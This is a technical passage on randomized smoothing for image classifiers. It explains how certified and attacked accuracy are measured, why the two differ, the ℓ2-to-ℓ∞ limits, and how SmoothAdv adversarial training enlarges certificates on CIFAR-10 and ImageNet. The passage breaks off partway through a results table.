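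Salman and colleagues found this attack quite weak in practice and suspected that the estimate varies too much from sample to sample. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the attacker sees only labels and the vote is even. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, the random error in an average of 128 samples has a length of about 3.5/σ. The Lipschitz bound on Φ⁻¹ limits the true gradient to about 0.4/σ, so the error is almost nine times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take nearly 10,000 samples per step, or almost half a million for a full-size ImageNet image. The plug-in estimate avoids this problem because each sample provides a gradient with a value for every pixel, whereas Stein's method gets a single number from each sample.

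*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used the gradient of the smoothed function to certify larger radii, but a related difficulty, error in estimating the gradient's length, reduced the gain.

### How many gradient samples are enough

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, using 20 steps and values of m from 1 to 128. With m = 1, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. As m increased, it became stronger, and accuracy under attack moved closer to the certified accuracy. They saw no noticeable improvement beyond m = 128.

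The attack probably does poorly at m = 1 because it overfits to the noise. With one reused noise sample, it can find a perturbation that fools f on that noisy copy but on few others. The two objectives are identical for a single sample, so the choice between them makes no difference here.

The plateau near 128 shows that sampling error no longer limited this attack. More steps or different starting points might still have found more adversarial examples, so the attack may not have been close to the best possible. A higher noise level or larger images could require more samples, so an evaluator should repeat the test, doubling m until the accuracy stops falling.

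At each radius, Salman and colleagues plotted the highest certified accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack among classifiers at four noise levels. The two values may come from different classifiers, so the gap between the curves is not necessarily the share of inputs that any one classifier leaves undecided.

### Scoring the attacked images

After the attack, the evaluator runs PREDICT on each altered image with n vote samples, which determine how often the classifier returns a class instead of abstaining. The quality of the perturbation depends on m, the number of gradient samples the attacker uses.

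Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error and found that measured accuracy under attack rises with the number of votes, n. Suppose an attack leaves the correct label with 55% of the vote and a single rival with 45%, so g is still right. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes, the correct label gets the 67 votes needed to avoid an abstention only about 1% of the time. With 1,000 votes, it needs 553 and succeeds a little under half the time. With 10,000, it almost always succeeds. The perturbation is the same in all three cases, so a low accuracy with few votes may be a poor measure of the attack's strength.

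Using a single random run instead of a vote also makes the measured accuracy unstable. Du and colleagues tested this on purification defences, which use a generative model to remove perturbations before classifying the image. These defences often add noise first, so their output is random, as in smoothing. In three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack was 48%, 57% and 58% when they scored each image with one run, and 55%, 57% and 58% when they combined 50 runs. A single run can overstate or understate accuracy. For one diffusion-based defence, using 50 runs instead of one lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 41.8% under an ℓ∞ attack but raised it from 70.0% to 77.7% under an ℓ2 attack.

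Some scoring rules understate robustness by treating chance errors as successful attacks. One is to stop the attack as soon as a single random run gives a wrong label. DiffAttack originally reduced the accuracy of a diffusion-based defence to 46.9%, but Du and colleagues measured 61.6% when they reran the attack and scored each resulting image with 50 runs. Another is to pick the step with the lowest accuracy after the attack has finished. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the accuracy of a purification defence fluctuated during a 100-step attack, with a mean of 28.1% over the second half and a minimum of 21.9%. Choosing the final image first and then scoring it with fresh noise avoids both errors.

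### Forced abstention

A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius R can make PREDICT abstain without changing g's label. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.64. For the worst-case linear classifier, a perturbation of length 0.60 leaves the top label with 53% of the vote. PREDICT abstains about 90% of the time with 1,000 votes, but almost never with 100,000.

The width of the vulnerable zone follows from the size of the majority that PREDICT requires. At α = 0.001 the leading label needs a share of about 1/2 + 1.65/√n. Near an even vote, the share in the worst case changes by about 0.4/σ per unit of distance. PREDICT therefore abstains more than half the time once the perturbation is within about

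4.1 · σ/√n

of R. At σ = 0.5 this zone is about 0.2 wide with 100 votes, 0.065 with 1,000 and 0.0065 with 100,000.

If abstentions count as errors, accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 test images have certificates at radius r. An attacker causes errors on the other 50 and pushes ten of the certified images into abstention, which leaves an attacked accuracy of 40%. All 50 certificates are still correct, because g still labels those images correctly. The inequality between the two measures applies to g's labels, which PREDICT does not always return with a finite number of votes. Only images whose certified radius is barely larger than r are vulnerable to this, and the effect should be small with the 100,000 votes that Salman and colleagues used.

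To keep the two figures comparable, an evaluator can count an attack as successful only if PREDICT returns a wrong label, and report abstentions separately. Where an abstention is itself a failure, the certificate needs to be stricter. Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a radius within which the top label keeps a chosen margin over its rivals. For two classes, requiring a share of at least q throughout the ball gives

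R_q = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q) ).

With 1,000 votes, PREDICT rarely abstains if the top label has a probability of 60%. Setting q = 0.6 in the example reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

### Searching for the nearest adversarial example

SmoothAdv with PGD tests one radius at a time. An attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation gives a distance for each image, and an evaluator can use these distances to calculate accuracy at every radius. Salman and colleagues adapted one such attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), to use the plug-in gradient.

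*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses certificates to guide the search for an adversarial example. At each point, the attack computes the certified radius. The label can't change within that radius, so the attack takes a step longer than the radius, in the direction that narrows the gap between the two leading labels. Once the label changes, the certificate at the new point guarantees that the wrong label also holds within a certified radius of that point. The attack can therefore move back towards the original image by almost that radius, and repeat this until it stops getting closer.

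On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median perturbation of 0.83. PGD succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92 and took four times as long. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the new attack had a median of 1.14 and PGD had a median of 2.05, but they succeeded on 63% and 82% of images, so the medians cover different sets of images. AutoAttack, the standard test suite, had a median of 4.00 on CIFAR-10. This may reflect its settings, because Cullen and colleagues found it too slow to tune as widely as PGD. All the attacks had to produce a wrong label that could itself be certified, which is harder than just changing the vote.

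### Choices that overstate robustness

A common shortcut is to attack only the base classifier f. An adversarial example for f may lie in a thin region of wrong labels, in which case most of its noisy copies fall outside that region. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, measured how well such examples survive smoothing. They ran PGD on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and computed the certified radius of the wrong label around each example on the smoothed classifier. A larger radius means a stronger attack. They compared these examples with points from the middle of large regions in which every input provably fools f. Across five networks, the PGD examples were on average only 16% to 48% as strong as those points.

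Transfer attacks reuse perturbations made for a different classifier, so they can be even weaker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used one to check its certificates, with 20 votes per input. Empirical robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper attributes the large margin to certifying with only 200 votes, but a weak attack would produce the same pattern. The paper also calculated empirical robustness only over inputs classified correctly before the attack, which raises it relative to certified accuracy. The attack was bounded in ℓ∞ and the certificate in ℓ2, as the paper notes, so the two figures are not upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy in the same norm.

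Poor gradients can have a larger effect than any of these. The plug-in gradient is easy to compute when f is a single network, but purification defences may run hundreds of steps before the classifier. Storing them all takes too much memory, so evaluators have often approximated the gradient. Du and colleagues recompute the intermediate steps as needed, which gives the exact gradient with roughly constant memory at about twice the running time. The table shows the accuracy of DiffPure, a diffusion-based defence, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

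| How the attack obtains its gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple substitute (BPDA) | 86.1% |
| Approximates it with the adjoint method (DiffPure's own evaluation) | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, rescored with 50 runs | 61.6% |
| Exact gradient | 42.8% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate re-evaluation of DiffPure that found 45.83% accuracy, close to the result with exact gradients. For a defence based on a different kind of generative model, an attack using exact gradients reduced accuracy from a published 54.9% to 6.1%. None of these defences had a certificate, so their accuracy under attack had no guaranteed lower bound.

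Randomness can also hide weaknesses from an attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) attacked DiffPure with one of AutoAttack's PGD variants. Measured accuracy was 88% with fresh noise on every run, 83% when the defence alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% when it always used the same one. An evaluator can therefore fix the noise to see how much of the apparent robustness arises because the attack handles randomness poorly. However, a fixed-noise version is a different classifier, so its accuracy is not an upper limit for the original.

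The number of steps needs the same scrutiny as the number of samples. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 200 PGD steps with 20 noise samples, ten times as many steps as the SmoothAdv test but far fewer samples. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, which tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages, extended its attack to 180 steps and added a restart to check whether the attack had converged. These changes lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, although the second estimate, based on only 20 pages, ranges from 2.5 to 30.

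The attack must also use the certificate's norm and stay within its radius. *TARO* (2026) reports that the DiffBreak attack reduced two diffusion-based purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by visual similarity instead of an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius. This result raises serious concerns about those purifiers, but it cannot contradict an ℓ2 certificate or provide the upper bound on robust accuracy to report beside one.

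A final check is to raise the budget until no classifier could succeed. An ℓ∞ budget of 128/255 lets an attacker turn any image a uniform grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to that of guessing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* ran this test on ten pages and found 30% and 35% accuracy for its two purifiers, which would be a sign that the attack may not be working if guessing is much less accurate. For a CIFAR-10 classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise, an ℓ2 budget of 27.7 is enough to turn any image grey.

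## Why the certified and attacked figures differ

The gap between the certified and attacked figures consists of the undecided images, which are neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked. Comparing several distances for a single image helps separate the causes of the gap.

### Four parts of the gap

Take an image x that CERTIFY certifies with the correct label. Let R_n be the radius it returns from n votes, r* the distance from x to the nearest input that g labels differently, and r_att the length of the shortest successful perturbation that an attack finds. Together with the two radius formulas, these distances come in a fixed order:

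R_n ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ≤ (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) ≤ r* ≤ r_att.

The first inequality fails with probability at most α, and the others always hold. Each of the four steps is one part of the gap:

1. A finite sample gives only a lower bound on p_A, so CERTIFY returns a smaller radius than the exact p_A would give.
2. The two-class formula replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, which may be much larger.
3. The theorem has to hold for every base classifier with the same p_A and p_B, including the one that is easiest to attack.
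4. The attack may miss adversarial examples that are closer than the ones it finds.

Drawing more votes shows how much sampling reduces the certified radius, and counting the runner-up's votes shows how much ignoring p_B reduces it. At 100,000 votes, sampling usually reduces the radius by only 1% or 2%, but by far more near the ceiling of 3.81σ.

Nobody can compute r* for a large network, so an evaluator can measure the gap between the certified and attacked figures but cannot tell how much of it comes from the theorem being loose and how much from the attack being weak.

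### A worked example

For a simple base classifier, we can calculate every distance in the chain except r_att, which depends on the attack. Suppose the input x is a single number, σ = 0.5, and f returns label A when |x| < 1 and label B otherwise. At x = 0, f returns A for a noisy copy if the noise is within two standard deviations of zero, so p_A = 0.954 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.69 ≈ 0.85.

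The smoothed label changes at about x = 1, because half of the noisy copies there fall beyond the right-hand limit and almost none fall beyond the left-hand limit, which is four standard deviations away. The true radius is therefore 18% larger than the certified one.

The certificate is smaller because it must also hold for a linear classifier with the same p_A. That classifier has all its errors on one side of x, beyond a boundary at 0.85. The errors of f lie on both sides of x, so moving towards those on one side means moving away from those on the other. If f were the linear classifier, the certified and true radii would both be 0.85.

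Now let the input have ten coordinates, and let f return A only if all ten are between −1 and 1. The probability that every coordinate stays in range is 0.9545¹⁰ ≈ 0.63, and the certified radius falls to 0.16. The nearest change of label is about 0.65 away, four times as far, and an attacker can reach it by shifting one coordinate. Noise can push the input past any of the twenty limits, which lowers p_A, but a short perturbation can move x much closer to only a few of them. With 14 coordinates, p_A is just above 1/2, the certified radius is 0.03 and the nearest change of label is about 0.3 away.

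The runner-up matters if f has more than two labels. Suppose the ten-coordinate classifier has ten other labels, one for each coordinate, and f returns the label of whichever coordinate is out of range, choosing at random if there are several. At x = 0, each of these labels has a probability of only 0.037, and the full formula gives a radius of 0.53. The true radius also grows, to about 0.93, because A can remain the most likely label with a probability below one half.

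| Distance from x = 0 | One coordinate | Ten coordinates, two labels | Ten coordinates, eleven labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified with 1,000 votes | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two-class formula, exact p_A | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Full formula, exact p_A and p_B | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Nearest change of label | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

An attack can fail even on a classifier this simple. The exact gradient at x = 0 is zero by symmetry, so PGD needs a random starting point to move. In the two-label case, an attack that shifts all ten coordinates equally must move the input a distance of 0.70 to succeed. It would fail with a budget of 0.67, although shifting one coordinate by 0.65 would succeed.

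### Attacking beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues tested how close their certificates came to the true radius on ImageNet, with σ = 0.25. For images that the classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for adversarial examples within 1.5R and 2R. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R.

Each successful attack gives an upper limit on r*. For at least 53% of these images, the nearest adversarial example is less than twice the certified radius away, so no valid method could double that radius. For at least 17%, no valid method could increase it by more than half.

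The attack's failures on the other 47% of images are much less informative. On those images, r* may be well above 2R, as in the ten-coordinate, two-label example, where even a perfect attack would fail at 2R, or there may be an adversarial example just outside R that this attack didn't find. A stronger attack could only raise the two percentages, so the test limits how loose the certificates are only on the images where the attack succeeded.

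A stronger attack would probably have succeeded more often. This one maximised the average loss, which is a poor substitute for the vote. It also took 20 steps of length 0.1, so it could move at most 2.0. With the usual 100,000 votes and the failure rate of 0.01 used in this test, the largest certified radius is about 0.98. For an image with that radius, the attack could reach the edge of the 2R ball only by moving in an almost straight line.

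### Tighter estimates of the vote

Using the full formula requires an upper bound on p_B as well as a lower bound on p_A. Any label could be the runner-up, so a simple method computes bounds for all of them and divides the failure rate α equally among them (a Bonferroni correction). With 1,000 labels and α = 0.001, each bound is allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 standard errors to 4.8, which can cancel the benefit of using p_B.

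*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces this margin by grouping labels so that there are fewer bounds to compute. The method uses a small first sample to identify the top label and the runner-up, and puts all the other labels in one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, the method separates out the group's most frequent label, and repeats this until the group has no more votes than the runner-up. It then draws fresh votes and computes a bound for each separate label and for the group. This usually leaves three to five bounds, and with four the margin is about 3.5 standard errors.

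In tests with 10,000 votes per image, the two-class formula did better at low noise levels, where most votes went to one label. The full formula with a Bonferroni correction did better at high noise levels, where the votes were more spread out. Grouping came close to the better method in both cases and beat both methods in some intermediate cases. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, which has many more labels than CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that better intervals do not fully explain the gap between certified and empirical robustness. It also gives a counterexample to the shortcut, used in some earlier work, of dividing α by two regardless of the number of labels.

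Discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure can also raise p_A, but Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can make the certificate false. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies and 90% of the remaining copies receive label A. Putting 0.9 into the two-class formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the theorem applies to the probability that a noisy copy is both kept and labelled A, which is only 9%.

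The simplest counterexample from Khilji and colleagues has a single input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which get one label, and above 1, which get another. At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the copies that pass the filter have the first label, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives the two labels probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136, and the full formula gives the correct radius of 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the claimed radii of a published filtering method. A small gap between the certified and attacked figures can therefore be a sign that the certificate is wrong.

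### Certificates that use the gradient

The theorem uses only the label probabilities at x. More information about g would rule out some of the worst cases.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to certify a smoothed classifier at an input x. The evaluator measures some properties of the classifier at x, considers every smoothed classifier with the same properties, and certifies the perturbations that are safe for all of them. If the only property is p_A, the result is the radius of Cohen and colleagues. Adding properties can enlarge the certified region but cannot shrink it.

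Second-order certificates also use the gradient of the smoothed probability. For a given p_A, this gradient is longest when f is linear, so a shorter gradient rules out the linear worst case. In the new worst case, f returns A between two parallel boundaries and another label outside them. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* independently derived the same certificate and proved that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and the gradient's length alone.

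In the worked example, the gradient at x = 0 is zero. With one coordinate, f is a slab, and the new certificate raises the certified radius from 0.85 to the true radius of 1.0. With ten coordinates and two labels, it raises the certified radius from 0.16 to 0.39, but the nearest change of label is 0.65 from x. A zero gradient means that the errors balance around x. Two opposite regions of error are enough for this, so the gradient doesn't show that the errors are actually spread over twenty limits.

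The gain is largest when the gradient is zero, but even then the certified radius rises only from 0.25σ to 0.68σ for p_A = 0.6. *Tight Second-Order Certificates* calls this limit on the possible gains a fundamental negative result, because the bound cannot be improved without further information. Mohapatra and colleagues found only marginal improvements in certified ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

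Including the gradient improved certified accuracy significantly for ℓ1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes, and for ℓ2 perturbations limited to the red channel of the image. These improvements were larger than the improvement for ordinary ℓ2 perturbations. With the gradient included, the certified region is no longer a ball, but extends farthest in the direction that increases the probability of A and least in the opposite direction. The ℓ2 radius depends only on the shortest extent, so it can stay almost the same while the region grows a great deal. If f is linear, the region grows from a ball to everything on the near side of the boundary, and the ℓ2 radius does not change.

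Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a useful estimate of the whole gradient vector would take about 10 billion votes for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the vector's length, which they estimated with 200,000 votes per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image.

In principle, this approach could close the gap between the certificate and r* for two labels. The value and all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed function at one point determine the function everywhere, so an evaluator who knew them all would know exactly where A loses its majority. But *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that derivatives beyond the gradient are hard to use, and that no existing certificate used them. Its own method gets extra information by sampling the vote under a second noise distribution.

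### How smooth the base classifier is

The worst-case classifier in the theorem switches labels abruptly, but a network's probabilities change more gradually. For smoothed classifiers that average probabilities instead of counting votes, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* calculates how much larger the radius becomes if the network's probability for a label can change by at most L per unit of distance. The worst case is then a ramp of width 1/L instead of a jump. Averaging the ramp over the noise gives a smoothed probability that falls more slowly, so the label changes farther from x.

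The gain depends on how wide the ramp is relative to the noise level. In the paper's example, L = 4 and σ = 0.12, so the ramp is about twice as wide as the noise level. Near an even vote, the formula gives a radius about 18% larger than the standard one. For a ResNet-110, the type of network that Cohen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the paper estimates L = 19 after training with σ = 0.5. If the network is also smoothed with σ = 0.5, the ramp is only a tenth as wide as the noise level, and the gain is less than 0.1%. This kind of smoothness may explain part of the gap at low noise levels, but hardly any of it for a standard network at σ = 0.5.

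The paper's main test used a LiResNet, a network designed to keep L small. It was trained with σ = 0.5 and smoothed with σ = 0.12. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy calculated from the adjusted radius was closer to accuracy under PGD than the standard certified accuracy was.

The adjusted radius is not a guarantee, as the paper makes clear. Finding a network's exact L is NP-hard, so the paper estimates it by searching for steep slopes near the image, and the search may miss the steepest. The calculation also uses the smoothed function's slope at the image itself, but a certificate would need the steepest slope anywhere within the radius. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a guaranteed upper bound on L, but for ResNet-110 this bound was between about 10¹⁰ and 10¹², far too large to improve the certificate.

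Estimating L near the image has a further problem. The paper's table of slopes covers only points within 0.15 of each image, but the noisy copies that determine the vote are typically about 6.7 away at σ = 0.12, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The network may be much steeper at that distance.

The attack in this test used 40 steps but did not target the smoothed classifier directly. According to the paper, the resulting accuracy is probably slightly too high. The adjusted certified accuracy may also be too high, because the search may underestimate L. Both curves could therefore overstate the classifier's true robustness even if they are close together.

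### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The gap widens further when an ℓ2 certificate is compared with an ℓ∞ attack. For an input with d values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r are at an ℓ2 distance of r√d from its centre. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74.

How much this conversion understates the ℓ∞ radius depends on the classifier. Suppose an attacker must change the score of a two-label linear classifier by m to reach its boundary. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is m divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, and the ℓ∞ distance is m divided by the sum of their absolute values. If all 3,072 weights are the same size, the conversion gives exactly the right ℓ∞ radius. If only one pixel value affects the score, the two distances are equal, and the conversion gives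 a radius 55 times too small.

The gradient could in principle distinguish these cases, but this requires estimating the sum of the absolute values of its components. Mohapatra and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows in proportion to d, which makes the estimate impractical. With 4 million votes per CIFAR-10 image, they improved only slightly on dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d.

Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ can still give good results at small radii. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, compared with the 53.9% they list for the best single network certified without smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just above the 1.74 needed for 8/255, their best certified accuracy was 24%, or 25% with extra training data, compared with 10% for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues.

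Accuracies under attack at 8/255 are much higher than certified ones. *Adversarial Robustness*, a benchmark page on CodeSOTA, lists 71.1% for the top network on RobustBench, though the best current figure may be higher. This is 47 points above the 24% that Salman and colleagues certified, but the two figures come from different classifiers, so the difference does not measure the gap for either. The 71.1% comes from a much larger network tested with AutoAttack. RobustBench's rules, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, exclude models that use randomness, so an ordinary smoothed classifier would not qualify.

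Measuring the gap for the smoothed classifier would require attacking it within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.74 would not give a valid upper limit on robust accuracy within that ball, because its perturbations could fall outside it.

### Limits in high dimensions

The factor of √d grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ℓ2 certificate gives an ℓ∞ radius one-seventh as large.

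Changing the noise distribution does not remove the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues cite three papers from 2020 that prove limits on smoothing certificates for ℓp norms. For large p, a certificate based only on label probabilities can have a radius of at most order d^(1/p − 1/2) if the classifier is to remain accurate, which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves the best ℓ∞ radius that such certificates allow. These limits do not rule out methods that use higher derivatives or show that smoothed classifiers are vulnerable at larger ℓ∞ radii.

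Given the ceiling of 3.81σ with 100,000 votes, certifying 8/255 requires a noise level of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on full-size ImageNet images. The latter is more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

Larger pictures tolerate more noise. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 on ImageNet would need noise of σ = 3.2. If an ImageNet picture were just a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged seven times in each direction, averaging each block of 49 pixels would reduce that noise to 0.46 without losing any detail. But real photographs contain finer detail that averaging destroys, and a classifier may need that detail to tell 1,000 classes apart. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had only 44% clean accuracy at σ = 1.00, less than a third of the noise the certificate would need.

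## Training on strong attacks to enlarge certificates

The size of a certificate depends on how reliably the base classifier labels noisy copies of an image, and training can improve that reliability. Gaussian training uses only images with random noise added. Salman and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier during training and trained the base classifier to label the attacked images correctly. They used the same certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues, so any increase in the certified radii had to come from a better base classifier.

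### One training update

For an image x with label y, an update in SmoothAdv training has four steps:

1. Draw m noise samples from N(0, σ²I).
2. Starting from x, take T steps of the SmoothAdv attack without moving farther than ε from x. Use the same m noise samples to estimate the gradient at every step.
3. Add each of those noise samples to the attacked image, which gives m noisy copies, all with the label y.
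4. Update the weights of the base classifier f to lower its loss on these copies.

In practice, the procedure handles a batch of images at once. The budget ε is zero for the first pass through the training data and rises to its full value over the first ten passes, so the network learns to classify noisy images before it is trained on strong attacks.

The attack greatly increases the computation needed for training. Each attack step runs a forward and a backward pass on each of m noisy copies of the image, and so does the weight update. With T attack steps, one image therefore needs m(T + 1) forward-and-backward passes. For T = 10 and m = 8, this is 88 passes, 80 for the attack and 8 for the update. Gaussian training with one noisy copy needs a single pass.

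Salman and colleagues report training times from a few hours to a few days on CIFAR-10, depending on T and m. On ImageNet they used one noise sample and one or two attack steps, or two to three passes per image. Training took two to six days on four graphics cards, a range that includes Gaussian training. The attacks add time only during training, because certifying an image takes the same number of votes however the network was trained.

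### How training raises the top-class probability

The radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so at a fixed noise level, training can enlarge it only by raising the top-class probability p_A. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 0.977, and a radius of 0.75 requires 0.9987. Gaussian training provides only a weak signal for raising p_A from 0.90 to 0.99, because at 0.90 most noisy copies of the image already have a low loss.

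A two-label linear classifier shows how training on attacked images can enlarge the certified radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the decision boundary is 0.64 from the image x, so that 90% of noisy copies of x get the correct label (p_A = 0.9). An attack with ε = 0.5 moves the image to within 0.14 of the boundary, where only 61% of noisy copies get the correct label. To raise that share back to 90%, training has to move the boundary to 1.14 from x. At x itself, p_A then rises to 98.9%, and the certified radius grows from 0.64 to 1.14.

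The attack in effect selects the noisy copies of an image that the classifier is most likely to misclassify. Gaussian training seldom produces those copies, because random noise in thousands of dimensions rarely moves an image far in any one direction.

### Surviving an attack does not imply a certificate

In the linear example, a classifier that labels an input correctly under every attack of size ε has a certified radius of at least ε at that input. No theorem guarantees the same for a neural network trained on such attacks.

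Even perfect robustness would not guarantee a large certificate. The smoothed label of the one-dimensional classifier described earlier never changes, yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1. This is possible because a certificate of ε requires the correct label to have a large majority at the centre of the ball, while robustness within ε only guarantees that it keeps its lead throughout the ball.

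A strong vote for the correct label at the attacked image gives only a weak guarantee at the original. Suppose the correct label has 90% of the vote after an attack of length 0.5, with σ = 0.5. The Lipschitz bound allows Φ⁻¹(p_A) at the original image to be as low as 1.28 − 1 = 0.28, which gives a certified radius of 0.14. A training attack may also miss the worst perturbation, and success on training images need not carry over to test images.

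Training against attacks of budget ε does not guarantee certification at radius ε, as the experiments of Salman and colleagues show. They trained some networks with σ = 0.12 and ε = 2.0, but with 100,000 votes that noise level cannot certify any radius above 0.46, however well the network resists attacks. Another network, trained with σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.0, certified 34% of test images at radius 1.0, although training had attacked every training image with that budget. The radii that training has produced can be found only by running CERTIFY.

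### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Taking the best network at each radius, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0, and from 4% to 16% at radius 2.25. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The ImageNet figures again come from a sample of only 500 test images.

Comparing the best network at each radius somewhat favours the new method, because Salman and colleagues chose among hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, while Cohen and colleagues had four, one for each noise level. A fairer test fixes the settings in advance, so the next table uses T = 10, m = 8 and ε = 1.0 throughout and compares networks at the same noise level.

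| σ | Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 65% | 55% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 64% | 57% | 49% | 41% | 34% | 22% |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 38% | 34% | 29% | 20% |

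Most of the improvement remains. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rises by 20 points, while clean accuracy falls by one point. At σ = 1.00, even clean accuracy rises. The largest certifiable radius does not change, so neither network with σ = 0.25 certifies anything at radius 1.0.

The 38% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. One network that reached it used σ = 0.50 and ε = 2.0 and had a clean accuracy of 57%, compared with 65% for the Gaussian-trained network at the same noise level.

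On CIFAR-10, the best new network at each radius tested is more robust than any of the old ones, not just easier to certify. Its certified accuracy is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, apart from the small error rate of the certificates. This bound was higher than the accuracy of every old network under the 20-step SmoothAdv attack described earlier, which is an upper bound on the old network's true robust accuracy.

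Abstentions fell as well. CERTIFY abstained on 15.2% of images for the Gaussian-trained classifier with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and on 3.3% for the best SmoothAdv classifier. At radius 1.25 the rate fell from 29.5% to 4.7%, partly because the best Gaussian-trained classifier used σ = 1.00 and the best SmoothAdv classifier used σ = 0.50. At radius 2.0 both used σ = 1.00, and the rate fell from 29.5% to 13.2%. CERTIFY abstains when it cannot establish a majority for the top label, so the drop shows that training also raised the top label's share of the vote on some images where it had been below or close to one half.

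### Which part of the attack matters

Attacking only the base classifier f helps less. Salman and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on f and trained on the resulting images, either without noise or with Gaussian noise added. SmoothAdv training gave noticeably higher certified accuracy than either version, even though all three methods used two attack steps and SmoothAdv used a single noise sample.

With one noise sample, SmoothAdv and the second version differ mainly in the order of their steps. SmoothAdv adds the noise first and then looks for a perturbation that fools f on that noisy copy. The other method looks for a perturbation of the clean image and then adds noise that was not used in the attack, which probably undoes much of the perturbation's effect. This difference may also explain why a single noise sample is useful in training, although it makes a poor attack for testing. SmoothAdv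 trains the network on the same noisy copy that it used for the attack, so the perturbation does not have to work on fresh noise.

**Gradient samples.** Networks trained with more noise samples tended to have higher certified accuracy. The detailed results also allow a comparison of m with T. All the SmoothAdv networks below used PGD with σ = 0.25 and ε = 1.0, and passes are counted per training image.

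| T | m | Passes | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 1 | 1 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 64% | 59% | 53% | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 63% | 56% | 51% | 46% |
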